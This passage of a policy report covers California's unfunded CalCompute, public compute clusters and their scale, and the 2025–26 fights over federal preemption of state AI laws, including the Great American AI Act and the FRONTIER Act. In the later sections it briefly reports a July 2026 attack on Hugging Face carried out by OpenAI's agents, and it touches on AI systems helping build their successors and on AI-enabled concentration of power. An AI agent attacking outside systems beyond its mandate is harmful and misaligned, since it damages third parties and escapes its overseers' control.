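- any proposed deals with companies, with proof that they respect the rule on public ownership

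The consortium must also try to place the cluster within the University of California. The consortium dissolves once the report is submitted, and the legislature has no duty to build anything.

The enacted text still makes all this depend on an appropriation. Until legislators approve the money, the consortium does not legally exist and the January deadline is not binding.

The 2026–27 budget does not seem to contain that money. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026) lists new spending by agency, including items as small as $5.3 million for stadium lighting at Berkeley, but does not list CalCompute under the Government Operations Agency or the University of California. The California State Budget's *General Government and Statewide Issues* does include $1 million to extend Poppy, an AI assistant the state built for its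 own employees. Neither document records a decision to reject CalCompute, and legislators could have paid for it from another fund or through a separate bill. But the UC CalCompute Coalition, which lobbies for the appropriation, says on its website that the consortium has no members because nobody has funded it.

A report by unpaid volunteers would cost very little, so the plan's price can't be the whole explanation. Legislators may be reluctant to commission a study that would naturally lead to a request for hundreds of millions of dollars.

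The coalition has started writing the report itself. Its partners include the Economic Security Project, Secure AI, TechEquity and Encode, so people from all three camps are still working on the measure a year after SB 53 passed. Its nonprofit, also called CalCompute, has asked donors for about $13,700, with $10,000 to rent computing power and the rest for AI writing and research tools. The state could ignore the report, because the officials who are meant to choose the consortium had no part in it.

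Meanwhile, California's colleges have built a modest public computing network, CENIC AIR, without waiting for CalCompute. It had 1,044 GPUs on more than 20 campuses in March 2026, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026). The colleges own the machines, and the centre operates them with CENIC, which runs the state's academic fibre network. The community colleges now want $21 million from the state for an AI service on CENIC AIR that would use open-weight models, which anybody can download and run.

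The universities are still buying from the big companies. Cal State has contracts with OpenAI worth roughly $56 million through 2029, more than two and a half times what the community colleges are requesting. The University of California announced another OpenAI deal in November 2026, and its spokesman told CalMatters that OpenAI's models are more advanced than open-weight ones. Even the community colleges' alternative relies on models such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and China's DeepSeek. Colleges can keep the models they have already downloaded, but the companies can decline to release new ones.

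### Programmes with machines

In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on NAIRR. Congress did not provide the money, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot a year later with resources from federal agencies and private partners. According to NSF, by September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners.

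Government Executive (2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into a permanent programme. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a $35 million award over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run NAIRR's operations with a partner in Texas. The award pays for a national portal, user support and coordination, while other providers will still supply the chips.

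NSF's new programme of regional AI hubs has a similar design. NSF pays for coordination, training and workforce development, but local partners must secure the technology, according to Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026). The programme offers about $100 million for up to ten hubs, each of which would receive $4 million to $12 million over five years. Applications closed on 4 November.

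The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. The House Science Committee has passed the House version (House Science Committee, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act*, 2026). The Senate version (*Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026) went to the Commerce Committee in April. The Senate bill's sponsors, two Republicans and two Democrats, say it would also improve the safety and reliability of AI (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans*, 2026).

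New York has gone further than California. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024, and it now has about $500 million in public and private money. A consortium of the state's universities and research institutes shares its computers, which are at the University at Buffalo. The first, Alpha, has 96 Nvidia H100 chips, and the second, Beta, has 288 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

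Britain built the largest of these clusters. Isambard-AI in Bristol cost about £225 million, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in July 2025. But budget changes have disrupted British public compute. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects its predecessor had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025.

### How far from the frontier?

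A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would take about eight years to perform 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in SB 53, and the chips would be long obsolete by then. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that AI training uses. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that speed. The cluster would then perform 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach the threshold in 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds.

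The table applies the same assumptions to real clusters. It counts each of Empire AI's Blackwell chips as two and a half H100s. The NAIRR figure comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which estimated that the pilot's initial resources equalled about 5,000 H100s.

| Programme | Money | Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | No appropriation found | None | Never, as things stand | Consortium not appointed |
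| CENIC AIR | Colleges buy their own machines | 1,044 GPUs | 7.6 years, if all were H100s | Running and growing |
| Empire AI | About $500 million | 96 H100s and 288 Blackwells | Nearly 10 years | Running |
| NAIRR pilot | Contributed resources, plus $35 million for operations | Equal to about 5,000 H100s | 19 months | Becoming permanent |
| Isambard-AI | £225 million | 5,448 | 17 months | Running |

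Meta would have needed about eight days to train one model if it could have used all 350,000 of its planned chips. The two government programmes with the most chips would also need far longer than the table suggests, because they serve hundreds of projects at once. In addition, chips training a large model must exchange data constantly, and the machines behind NAIRR and CENIC AIR are in many places.

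Vouchers could get a single team closer to the frontier than a small cluster could, because the team could rent many chips at once. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the $100 million in credits that National Compute planned to donate would buy 40 million hours. At 40% utilisation, that comes to almost 6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than half of SB 53's threshold. But a government would have to give all the credits to one project, and a provider would need enough spare chips. Existing gifts are much smaller. The cloud company Voltage Park pledged NAIRR one million H100 hours, according to NSF, enough to reach about 1.4% of the threshold at the same utilisation.

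The gap in budgets is even wider than the gap in chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Financial Times figures, reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, or almost $2 billion a day. At that rate, the four companies would spend Empire AI's entire budget in about six hours, the cost of Isambard-AI in less than four, and NSF's money for regional hubs in an hour and a quarter. The total includes warehouses, offices and servers unrelated to AI, but a tenth of it would still be more than a hundred times Empire AI's budget.

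Public compute on this scale can support useful models well below the frontier, but it will not create a rival to OpenAI or Google. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Apertus needed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the threshold. Isambard-AI could do that in about five weeks. A state could therefore train a model for its own courts or schools, on data it chose, without matching the companies' budgets, though the model would be less capable than the best commercial ones.

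### Does public money strengthen the companies it is meant to counter?

AI ethics advocates made the main objection to public compute before any of these programmes existed. In 2021 the AI Now Institute and the research institute Data & Society published a critique of the proposed NAIRR. They argued that the NAIRR would probably rely on infrastructure from the largest technology companies, and so extend those companies' influence over research while claiming to democratise it. Public money or prestige would draw more academics into systems that the companies own and design. They also questioned whether the public needed more AI that depends on enormous computing power.

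The pilot gave them some support. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft were among its partners, and Amazon contributed credits for its own cloud, enough for at least 20 projects, according to NSF. Graduate students who learn on Amazon's tools have a reason to keep using them when the credits run out. The House Science Committee lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include the largest cloud companies, among the organisations that endorse the CREATE AI Act. Those companies would be unlikely to back a programme that they expected to take their customers.

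The sums are too small to matter to Amazon's revenue, but the critics also worried about who sets the direction of research, which a company can influence with little money.

Another argument is that vouchers can help smaller cloud companies. Voltage Park is much smaller than Amazon, and two other challengers, Vultr and Crusoe, support National Compute. Vouchers that only such companies could redeem would make the cloud market slightly less concentrated. But the challengers mostly buy Nvidia chips too, so the money would still reach one of the most dominant companies in the industry.

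Public ownership is a better answer, and SB 53 adopts it. A publicly owned cluster does not steer its users toward a particular cloud company, and the state can set its rules and keep its prices stable. A public cluster still needs chips, though, and both Empire AI and Isambard-AI bought theirs from Nvidia. SB 53 also leaves companies a way to get involved, because the University of California may accept private donations for CalCompute if the project goes there. The only safeguard is that the consortium's report must describe any proposed partnerships in detail and show that they comply with the rule on public ownership.

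The objection is therefore strongest against vouchers and donated credits, which the federal programme mainly offers. A well-funded public cluster would largely resolve it, but California has not funded one.

### Could public compute make AI more dangerous?

Anjney Midha, a co-founder of National Compute, told Politico that there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, Antena 3 reports. Anti-monopoly advocates may welcome this, but many safety advocates would dread thousands of companies racing to build the most powerful AI. Governments can count chips more easily than ideas or data, but the more widely chips spread, the harder it becomes to know who is training what.

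Public clusters are unlikely to produce frontier models, since none of them could train one in a reasonable time. A more plausible risk is that research done on them will help larger AI developers. An academic who finds a cheaper way to train models will usually publish it, and a company with a hundred times as many chips will then benefit more than she does. Even a small cluster is also big enough to retrain an open-weight model to help with cyberattacks or weapons.

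Safety advocates who support public compute can reply that companies already do far more capabilities research than universities, while independent safety research is short of chips, so another thousand chips would expand capabilities research by a tiny proportion and independent safety research by a large one. How much the chips add to safety research depends on who gets to use them. A committee that allocates computing hours can reserve a share for safety research and reject dangerous projects, if that is part of its job. The British government promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to the public machines. SB 53 requires the consortium to recommend a process for choosing users and projects, but it sets no share for safety and doesn't require the consortium to consider misuse, though the coalition's own plan for the report does.

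### What a small cluster can test

Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a 70-billion-parameter model marks down job applicants with names common among Black Americans. She takes 50,000 CVs, makes two versions of each that differ only in the name, and has the model score all 100,000. At 2,000 tokens each, the model must process 2 × 10⁸ tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the audit needs about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Even if H100 chips ran at only a tenth of their top speed, this would take about three days of one chip's computing time, or about five minutes spread across a thousand chips.

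The same arithmetic applies to a safety test in which a model answers 100,000 questions about making pathogens. Tests of AI agents that work for hours or days need much more computing power, as does interpretability research, which records what happens inside a model as it runs. A cluster the size of Empire AI could still handle both.

Testers can only do this with models that they can download. OpenAI keeps the weights of its most capable models on its own computers, so outsiders test them by sending questions over the internet. The company runs the models on its own chips and decides how much access to allow and at what price. For such tests, a researcher needs credits and permission more than a computing cluster. OpenAI offered the NAIRR pilot up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. The offer is generous, but it leaves the company supplying the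 resources used to examine it.

Public compute would help most with the independent study of open-weight models, including the Chinese and American ones that California's colleges already run. It would help less with scrutiny of the frontier models that SB 53 is about. A law could require developers to lend their weights to a secure public cluster, but many safety advocates would oppose this because weights would be easier to steal from a university machine with hundreds of users than from a company's own servers. The alternative is to let independent testers work inside the companies, as OpenAI has begun to do on its own terms. SB 53 doesn't require companies to lend their weights or admit testers.

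## Where did the alliances hold, and where did they break?

Congress can override state laws such as SB 53 and AB 2013. Since 2025, the technology industry's allies in Washington have tried several times to override them, and the three groups have opposed these attempts together more consistently than they have cooperated on anything else. This became harder in 2026, when a federal bill combined much of what safety advocates wanted with an override of state laws that their partners valued.

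### The ten-year ban

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. Demand Progress, which campaigns against corporate power, drafted a protest letter with 141 signatories (Duffy, 2025, *House Republicans want to stop states from regulating AI*). The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) reproduces the list. DAIR and Data & Society signed from the ethics side, and the American Economic Liberties Project and Public Citizen from the anti-monopoly side. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that lobbies on AI risks, were almost the only signatories from the safety side.

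Two years earlier, DAIR had accused safety advocates of drawing attention away from people AI was already hurting. Now it signed a letter that warned of unfair rents, civil rights abuses and AI-assisted biological weapons in a single sentence. The signatories admitted they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" over other parts of the budget bill. They could unite on this clause because it threatened every state AI law, so each group could defend its own interests without giving anything up.

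Republicans in the states objected too. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption* publicised a letter from 260 state legislators, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn that removed the ban. The margin makes preemption look more unpopular than it was, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn fell through. By September Cruz was calling the idea "not at all dead", as Butler (2025) recalls in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*.

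Supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* describes another joint letter, with more than 250 signatories, including Mozilla and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. A smaller letter of 2 December, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), is better evidence of loyalty because its signatories had something to gain from a deal. They included the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, Daniel Kokotajlo and Stuart Russell. All of them wanted Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but they wrote that such protections "must never be traded for preemption."

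That was only partly a sacrifice, since the trade would have been bad for whistleblowers too. They argued that a right to report lawbreaking does little good once Congress has eliminated the laws that companies might break, and that preemption would also remove SB 53's protection for people who warn of legal but catastrophic dangers.

The final defence bill omitted the clause. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tells the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denies some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president cannot cancel state laws by order. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia made a similar case to the Federal Communications Commission, which was considering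 whether it could override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reports that two of them, from Tennessee and Utah, were Republicans.

Even without a change in federal law, states retreated on AI regulation. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that HB 286, a Republican's bill on frontier models, was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without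 dissent and then died in the Senate. Colorado's change hurt ethics advocates most, and the failure of Utah's bill hurt safety advocates most. Joint letters to Congress could do little about either, since the pressure was on one state legislature at a time.

### Federal safety rules, at a price

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its rules on safety frameworks and incident reports resemble SB 53's, but the draft went further. Licensed auditors would inspect the largest developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft also had sections on whistleblowers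 and the national research computing programme, so it touched three of the four measures, as SB 53 had.

In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the ban would cover AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, and parts of the state's law on watermarking AI-generated content. The federal version would override SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

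Charlie Bullock, a LawAI researcher who calls himself "an AI safety guy", argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft would replace weaker state safety rules with stronger federal ones. He noted that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare, general framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such documents. Federal officials could also license auditors and police their conflicts of interest. Illinois has no such power, and its auditors will be competing for business from the companies they inspect. Bullock added that the federal government needs years to build up the staff and skill for stricter rules, and should start before a crisis.

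The draft House bill would have given artists and civil rights lawyers much less. It would have eliminated AB 2013 without setting a comparable duty to disclose training data. CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* reports that Public Citizen criticized the bill for not addressing discrimination in housing and employment, deepfakes or "growing market concentration".

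Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter dated 18 June, has well over 100 signatories, including the AI Now Institute, Data & Society, the Open Markets Institute, the American Economic Liberties Project, several large unions, and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group. The letter calls the state ban "the heart of this proposal" but concedes that the transparency and audit rules are worth having if Congress passes them separately.

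Its main argument is that nobody can cleanly separate how a company develops a model from how people use it. If a state forbids a chatbot from explaining how to make a bioweapon, or a lending model from rejecting applicants because of their race, it is in practice telling the developer how to train the model. Companies could therefore challenge almost any AI law as a rule on development, and an attorney general with a small budget might give up before reaching court. Bullock read the phrase "specifically regulating" as fairly narrow, but he too thought a court would apply it to more than the three state safety laws. Since no earlier preemption law uses the phrase, both readings are guesses about what judges would do.

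ARI and Encode did not sign that letter but opposed the draft in other ways. They joined Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others to gather thousands of petitions from voters in Trahan's home state, where ARI also ran advertisements (MacKenzie, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*). The Tech Oversight Project (2026) published polls of likely voters in both sponsors' districts and said the draft would give companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "more power, not less". Software trade associations welcomed the draft.

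The safety groups had refused federal audits, the provision they had most regretted losing from SB 53. A cynic could still say they acted in their own interest, because preemption would have stopped states from writing tougher safety laws for three years, including laws to keep a dangerous model off the market, which the draft itself would not have done. Bullock judged the draft harmful overall for that kind of reason. He also thought its whistleblower section added little, because it protected only reports of broken federal law, which California's older law already covers.

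But he predicted that an "overwhelming majority" of the safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if it displaced only state laws on catastrophic risk and replaced them with strong federal ones. He thought child safety groups might shift too, but did not discuss whether the other partners would.

### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Obernolte came close to meeting that condition seven weeks later, on 23 July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. It kept the rules for the most advanced models and narrowed the preemption clause to three subjects: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The act explicitly exempts state laws on the protection of minors, the use of AI by businesses and individuals, and government purchasing, as well as laws of general application. If the sponsors' description of the act is accurate, AB 2013 would probably survive.

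Several safety groups immediately changed their tone. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", and Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better", though both still wanted changes. *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, collects these reactions from nine organisations, none of them a trade union, a civil rights group or an anti-monopoly group. A sponsor's office picks favourable quotations, so the list shows who was willing to be quoted but not what everyone else thought of the bill.

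Public Knowledge, a consumer group that often criticises large technology companies, followed in August or soon after. It had opposed the June draft because its preemption clause was too broad. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*, the sponsors rewrote the clause in response, and Public Knowledge then called the bill "the best proposal (so far)". This may be the clearest gain from bargaining, since Public Knowledge helped save privacy and consumer protection laws for others who had refused to negotiate.

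Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) held out. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected that state laws would lapse immediately, while the private auditing market meant to replace them would take years to set up. The June draft's freeze would have expired after three years, but the new clause had no end date. The bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. It also let companies decide whether the benefits of a high-risk model justified releasing it, although the government could halt deployment. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, shared Carson's worry about the gap between state and federal rules, but it praised the bill and sought to improve it from the inside rather than attack it.

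After the attack on Hugging Face, many of these groups came back together. On 16 September twenty organisations sent the Senate a letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The safety side included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Demand Progress, the Tech Oversight Project and Economic Security Project Action also signed, along with Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that states may build on.

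The letter, which Public Citizen signed in 2026, says that the most advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." In 2023, claims like this divided people who worried about AI.

AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society, the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project are missing, as are the unions and civil rights groups that signed the earlier letters. They may not have been invited, but the letter also contains little for them. It does not mention discrimination, training data, workers or market power, and it includes whistleblower protections only in a list of other measures that "deserve Congress's attention." The coalition agreed on more than it had in 2025, but fewer kinds of groups took part.

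### Where the bills stand

None of this has become law. Obernolte and Trahan divided the rest of their draft into eleven bills, which passed the House Science Committee in the summer but had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where he wanted a hearing in November.

The November elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, changed the bargain. On 19 November Trahan released an outline with "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people better than the federal one. The twenty organisations had asked for this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The new version would also require disclosures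 and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan had still not published the full text at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the next Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, so Trahan will need Republican votes for whatever she writes. Some Republicans may be willing. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's HB 286, told a panel in December that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Bullock proposed a similar exchange. Butler told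 the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave any direct conflicts to the courts. Under a federal floor, somebody would still have to decide which of two laws protects people better, and companies would litigate that.

### Private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification, an idea that California adopted in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover independent audits and a registry of auditors. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea across the country, wants private verification bodies to compete for business under a government licence. Fathom (2026) argues that legislators should set only the goal, which in the FRONTIER Act is adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The verifiers would keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable.

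As critics feared, an early version of SB 813 would have let developers use certification by a private body as a defence when injured people sued. Ethics and anti-monopoly advocates want companies to pay for harm, so they have reason to reject that kind of certificate. The registry in AB 1405 is easier to support because it covers audits for bias as well as for catastrophic risk.

Safety advocates disagree among themselves about private verifiers. Fathom and AVERI favour them. Bullock accepts them if federal officials write strict rules, but otherwise expects them to become rubber stamps. Carson of ARI doubted that the market would be ready in time. The September letter, which both ARI and Encode signed, insisted that the government set the standards and that evaluators be independent of the companies. Fathom did not sign, although its own model also has a public standard, so the dispute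 is mainly about how much officials should leave to the verifiers.

### A ballot measure with OpenAI

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, supported SB 53. It also backed AB 1064, a bill to keep children away from chatbots that pose certain risks. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, Common Sense filed a California ballot measure with a similar rule. OpenAI filed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two organizations agreed to promote a single measure, with at least $10 million from OpenAI.

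The deal removed a rich opponent for Common Sense in what would have been an expensive campaign. But it also let OpenAI help write the rules for its own product while Adam Raine's parents were suing the company over the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. Groups that distrust corporate self-regulation were unlikely to welcome that. In September Common Sense signed the letter to the Senate, which says that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on safety.

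The two positions are less contradictory than they look. Common Sense wanted protections for children and would accept them from whichever side could deliver them. It opposed preemption because preemption threatened those protections, and it signed the letters of May 2025 and June 2026 for the same reason. The other groups could depend on its support only on that subject, and they had no agreement with it that covered ballot measures.

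### Pauses and data centres

Advocates of halting AI development disagree about which kinds of development to halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement united left and right more than the three groups.

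In December 2025 Food & Water Watch, an environmental organisation, brought together more than 230 groups to call for a national moratorium on new data centres, mainly because of their electricity and water use and their effect on the climate. Food & Water Watch then signed the June letter against the Great American AI Act, as did Memphis Community Against Pollution, which has fought the gas turbines that power xAI's data centre in Memphis. Local campaigners need state and local law to block a data centre, so they had their own reason to oppose federal preemption.

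Stopping the construction of data centres would slow every use of AI, including harmless ones, and companies could build abroad instead, whereas a ban on superintelligence would leave thousands of ordinary data centres running. Senator Bernie Sanders backs a moratorium on data centres for reasons ranging from electricity bills to the loss of human control, but few organisations combine the two arguments as easily as he does.

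A moratorium might also cover the public compute that anti-monopoly advocates want, but the conflict is small in practice. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips draws roughly 1.3 megawatts including its servers, a tiny fraction of what the largest commercial sites use, so a size threshold would exempt it.

The groups also reacted differently to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 researchers and executives at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI asked the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down later, which is much less than a pause. On 31 July a group of watchdog organisations asked Congress to investigate what had happened, and a legislator could easily support both requests.

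### Open weights

The aims of anti-monopoly and safety advocates conflict most directly over open-weight models. A startup or university that can run a model on its own machines does not need OpenAI's permission or have to pay its prices. But a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them, so a model that turns out to help with bioweapons stays available. Users can also strip out a model's safeguards through further training.

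In July 2026, more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, urged the Trump administration not to restrict open-weight models. They argued that limits would consolidate power among a few developers and hurt small businesses that rely on cheap Chinese models. This is an anti-monopoly argument from some of the most powerful companies in the industry. Nvidia sells chips to everybody who runs such models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. The signatories also had a safety argument, since Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to contain the attack by OpenAI's agents.

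Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he opposed a blanket ban but wanted to limit China's access to chips, act against companies that train their models on the outputs of others' models, and require safety tests for all "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed. The testing rule would formally apply to everyone, but it would burden the open models that compete with Anthropic's paid ones more, because a company that has published a model's weights cannot patch a flaw that a later test reveals.

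Ethics advocates do not fall neatly on either side of the dispute over open weights. "Open (For Business)", a 2023 paper by David Widder, Sarah Myers West of AI Now and Meredith Whittaker of Signal, argues that openness does little by itself to spread power, because training and running large models still takes data, labour and computing power that a few companies control. Anyone persuaded by this has less reason to fight for open weights as a cure for monopoly, but the argument does not show that releasing them is safe. Safety advocates also have a reason to want open weights, since they allow independent testing.

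A compromise would be to require tests before release and restrict only the models that fail them, leaving most models unrestricted. This would suit both aims if somebody other than the largest developers decided what counts as failure and helped small developers pay for the tests.

### Money and trust

People who distrust safety groups' motives often start with their donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder, and its money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested early in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has funded many smaller safety groups, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Both men were interested in AI safety before they owned shares in Anthropic, but those shares would lose value if regulators stopped the company from selling its best models.

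In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that Carson, the president of ARI, had founded with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Public First Action supports transparency rules and opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, opposes it with more than $100 million from donors who include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

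In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company exaggerates danger to win rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main duties. That is a good answer about one law, but it does not address the worry, which ethics critics raised in 2023, that warnings of enormous danger also advertise AI as enormously powerful.

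Carson's record does not fit the idea that Anthropic's money captured its allies and kept them from asking for anything that could hurt the company. ARI rejected the June draft and held out longer than Encode over the FRONTIER Act. It also signed the September letter, which accuses AI companies of breaking the public's trust and asks for government standards that would bind Anthropic as much as OpenAI. ARI was not following orders, but donors can also influence a movement by deciding which groups grow. A group that asked for the breakup of cloud companies or an end to frontier development would probably have had more trouble getting this money.

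Funding also complicates the other camps. The Omidyar Network, which has funded Encode, draws on the fortune of eBay's founder, and Common Sense Media backed the same measure with $10 million from OpenAI. People who distrust a partner's donors can still easily check what the partner supports by reading the joint letters it signs.

### Camps and deals

The groups divided over preemption mainly by how they thought about compromise. Encode, from the safety side, and Public Knowledge, from the consumer side, both opposed the June draft, welcomed its successor and kept asking for more. ARI and AVERI, both concerned with catastrophic risk, took opposite attitudes to the same bill. The old camps mattered more in which issues groups took up. As federal proposals narrowed to catastrophic risk, the best-known ethics and anti-monopoly organisations dropped off the list of signatories while consumer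 groups stayed, though nobody publicly denounced a partner over it.

| Dispute | Who stood together | Who split or stayed out | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state laws, 2025 | DAIR, Data & Society, American Economic Liberties Project, Public Citizen, ARI, Encode | None of the three camps | The ban threatened every group's laws |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | AI Now, Open Markets, Public Citizen, Alliance for Secure AI; ARI and Encode in a separate campaign | Bullock would accept it with narrower preemption | It offered stronger safety rules but would have overridden AB 2013 |
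| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Encode, Public Knowledge, AVERI, Fathom and Bullock, most with reservations | ARI demanded major changes | Disagreement over how much to accept now |
| Letter for a federal floor, September 2026 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Future of Life Institute, ARI, Public Citizen, Tech Oversight Project | AI Now, DAIR, Open Markets and the unions did not sign | The letter deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk |
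| Private verifiers | Fathom and AVERI; Bullock if federal rules are strict | ARI doubted that they would be ready in time | Disagreement over what to leave to a market |
| Children's ballot measure, 2026 | Common Sense Media and OpenAI | Common Sense's position sat badly with the September letter it later signed | It put children's protections ahead of keeping companies out of rule-writing |
| Pause, ban or halt | Safety advocates on superintelligence; environmental groups on data centres | The two campaigns mostly ran separately | They want to stop different things |
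| Open-weight models | Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, with an anti-monopoly argument | Anthropic wanted mandatory tests; AI Now's West doubted that openness spreads power | Open release weakens dependence on a few sellers but is irreversible |

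## Would these measures prevent an extreme concentration of power?

The disputes over preemption and open weights were about how far governments and rivals should be able to constrain AI companies. Few of the bills address the possibility that somebody will use AI to gain power that nobody can take away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration of power is not by itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. By that standard, a measure helps if it keeps courts, voters, competitors or dissenting employees able to push back.

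### Dominance, coups and unchecked states

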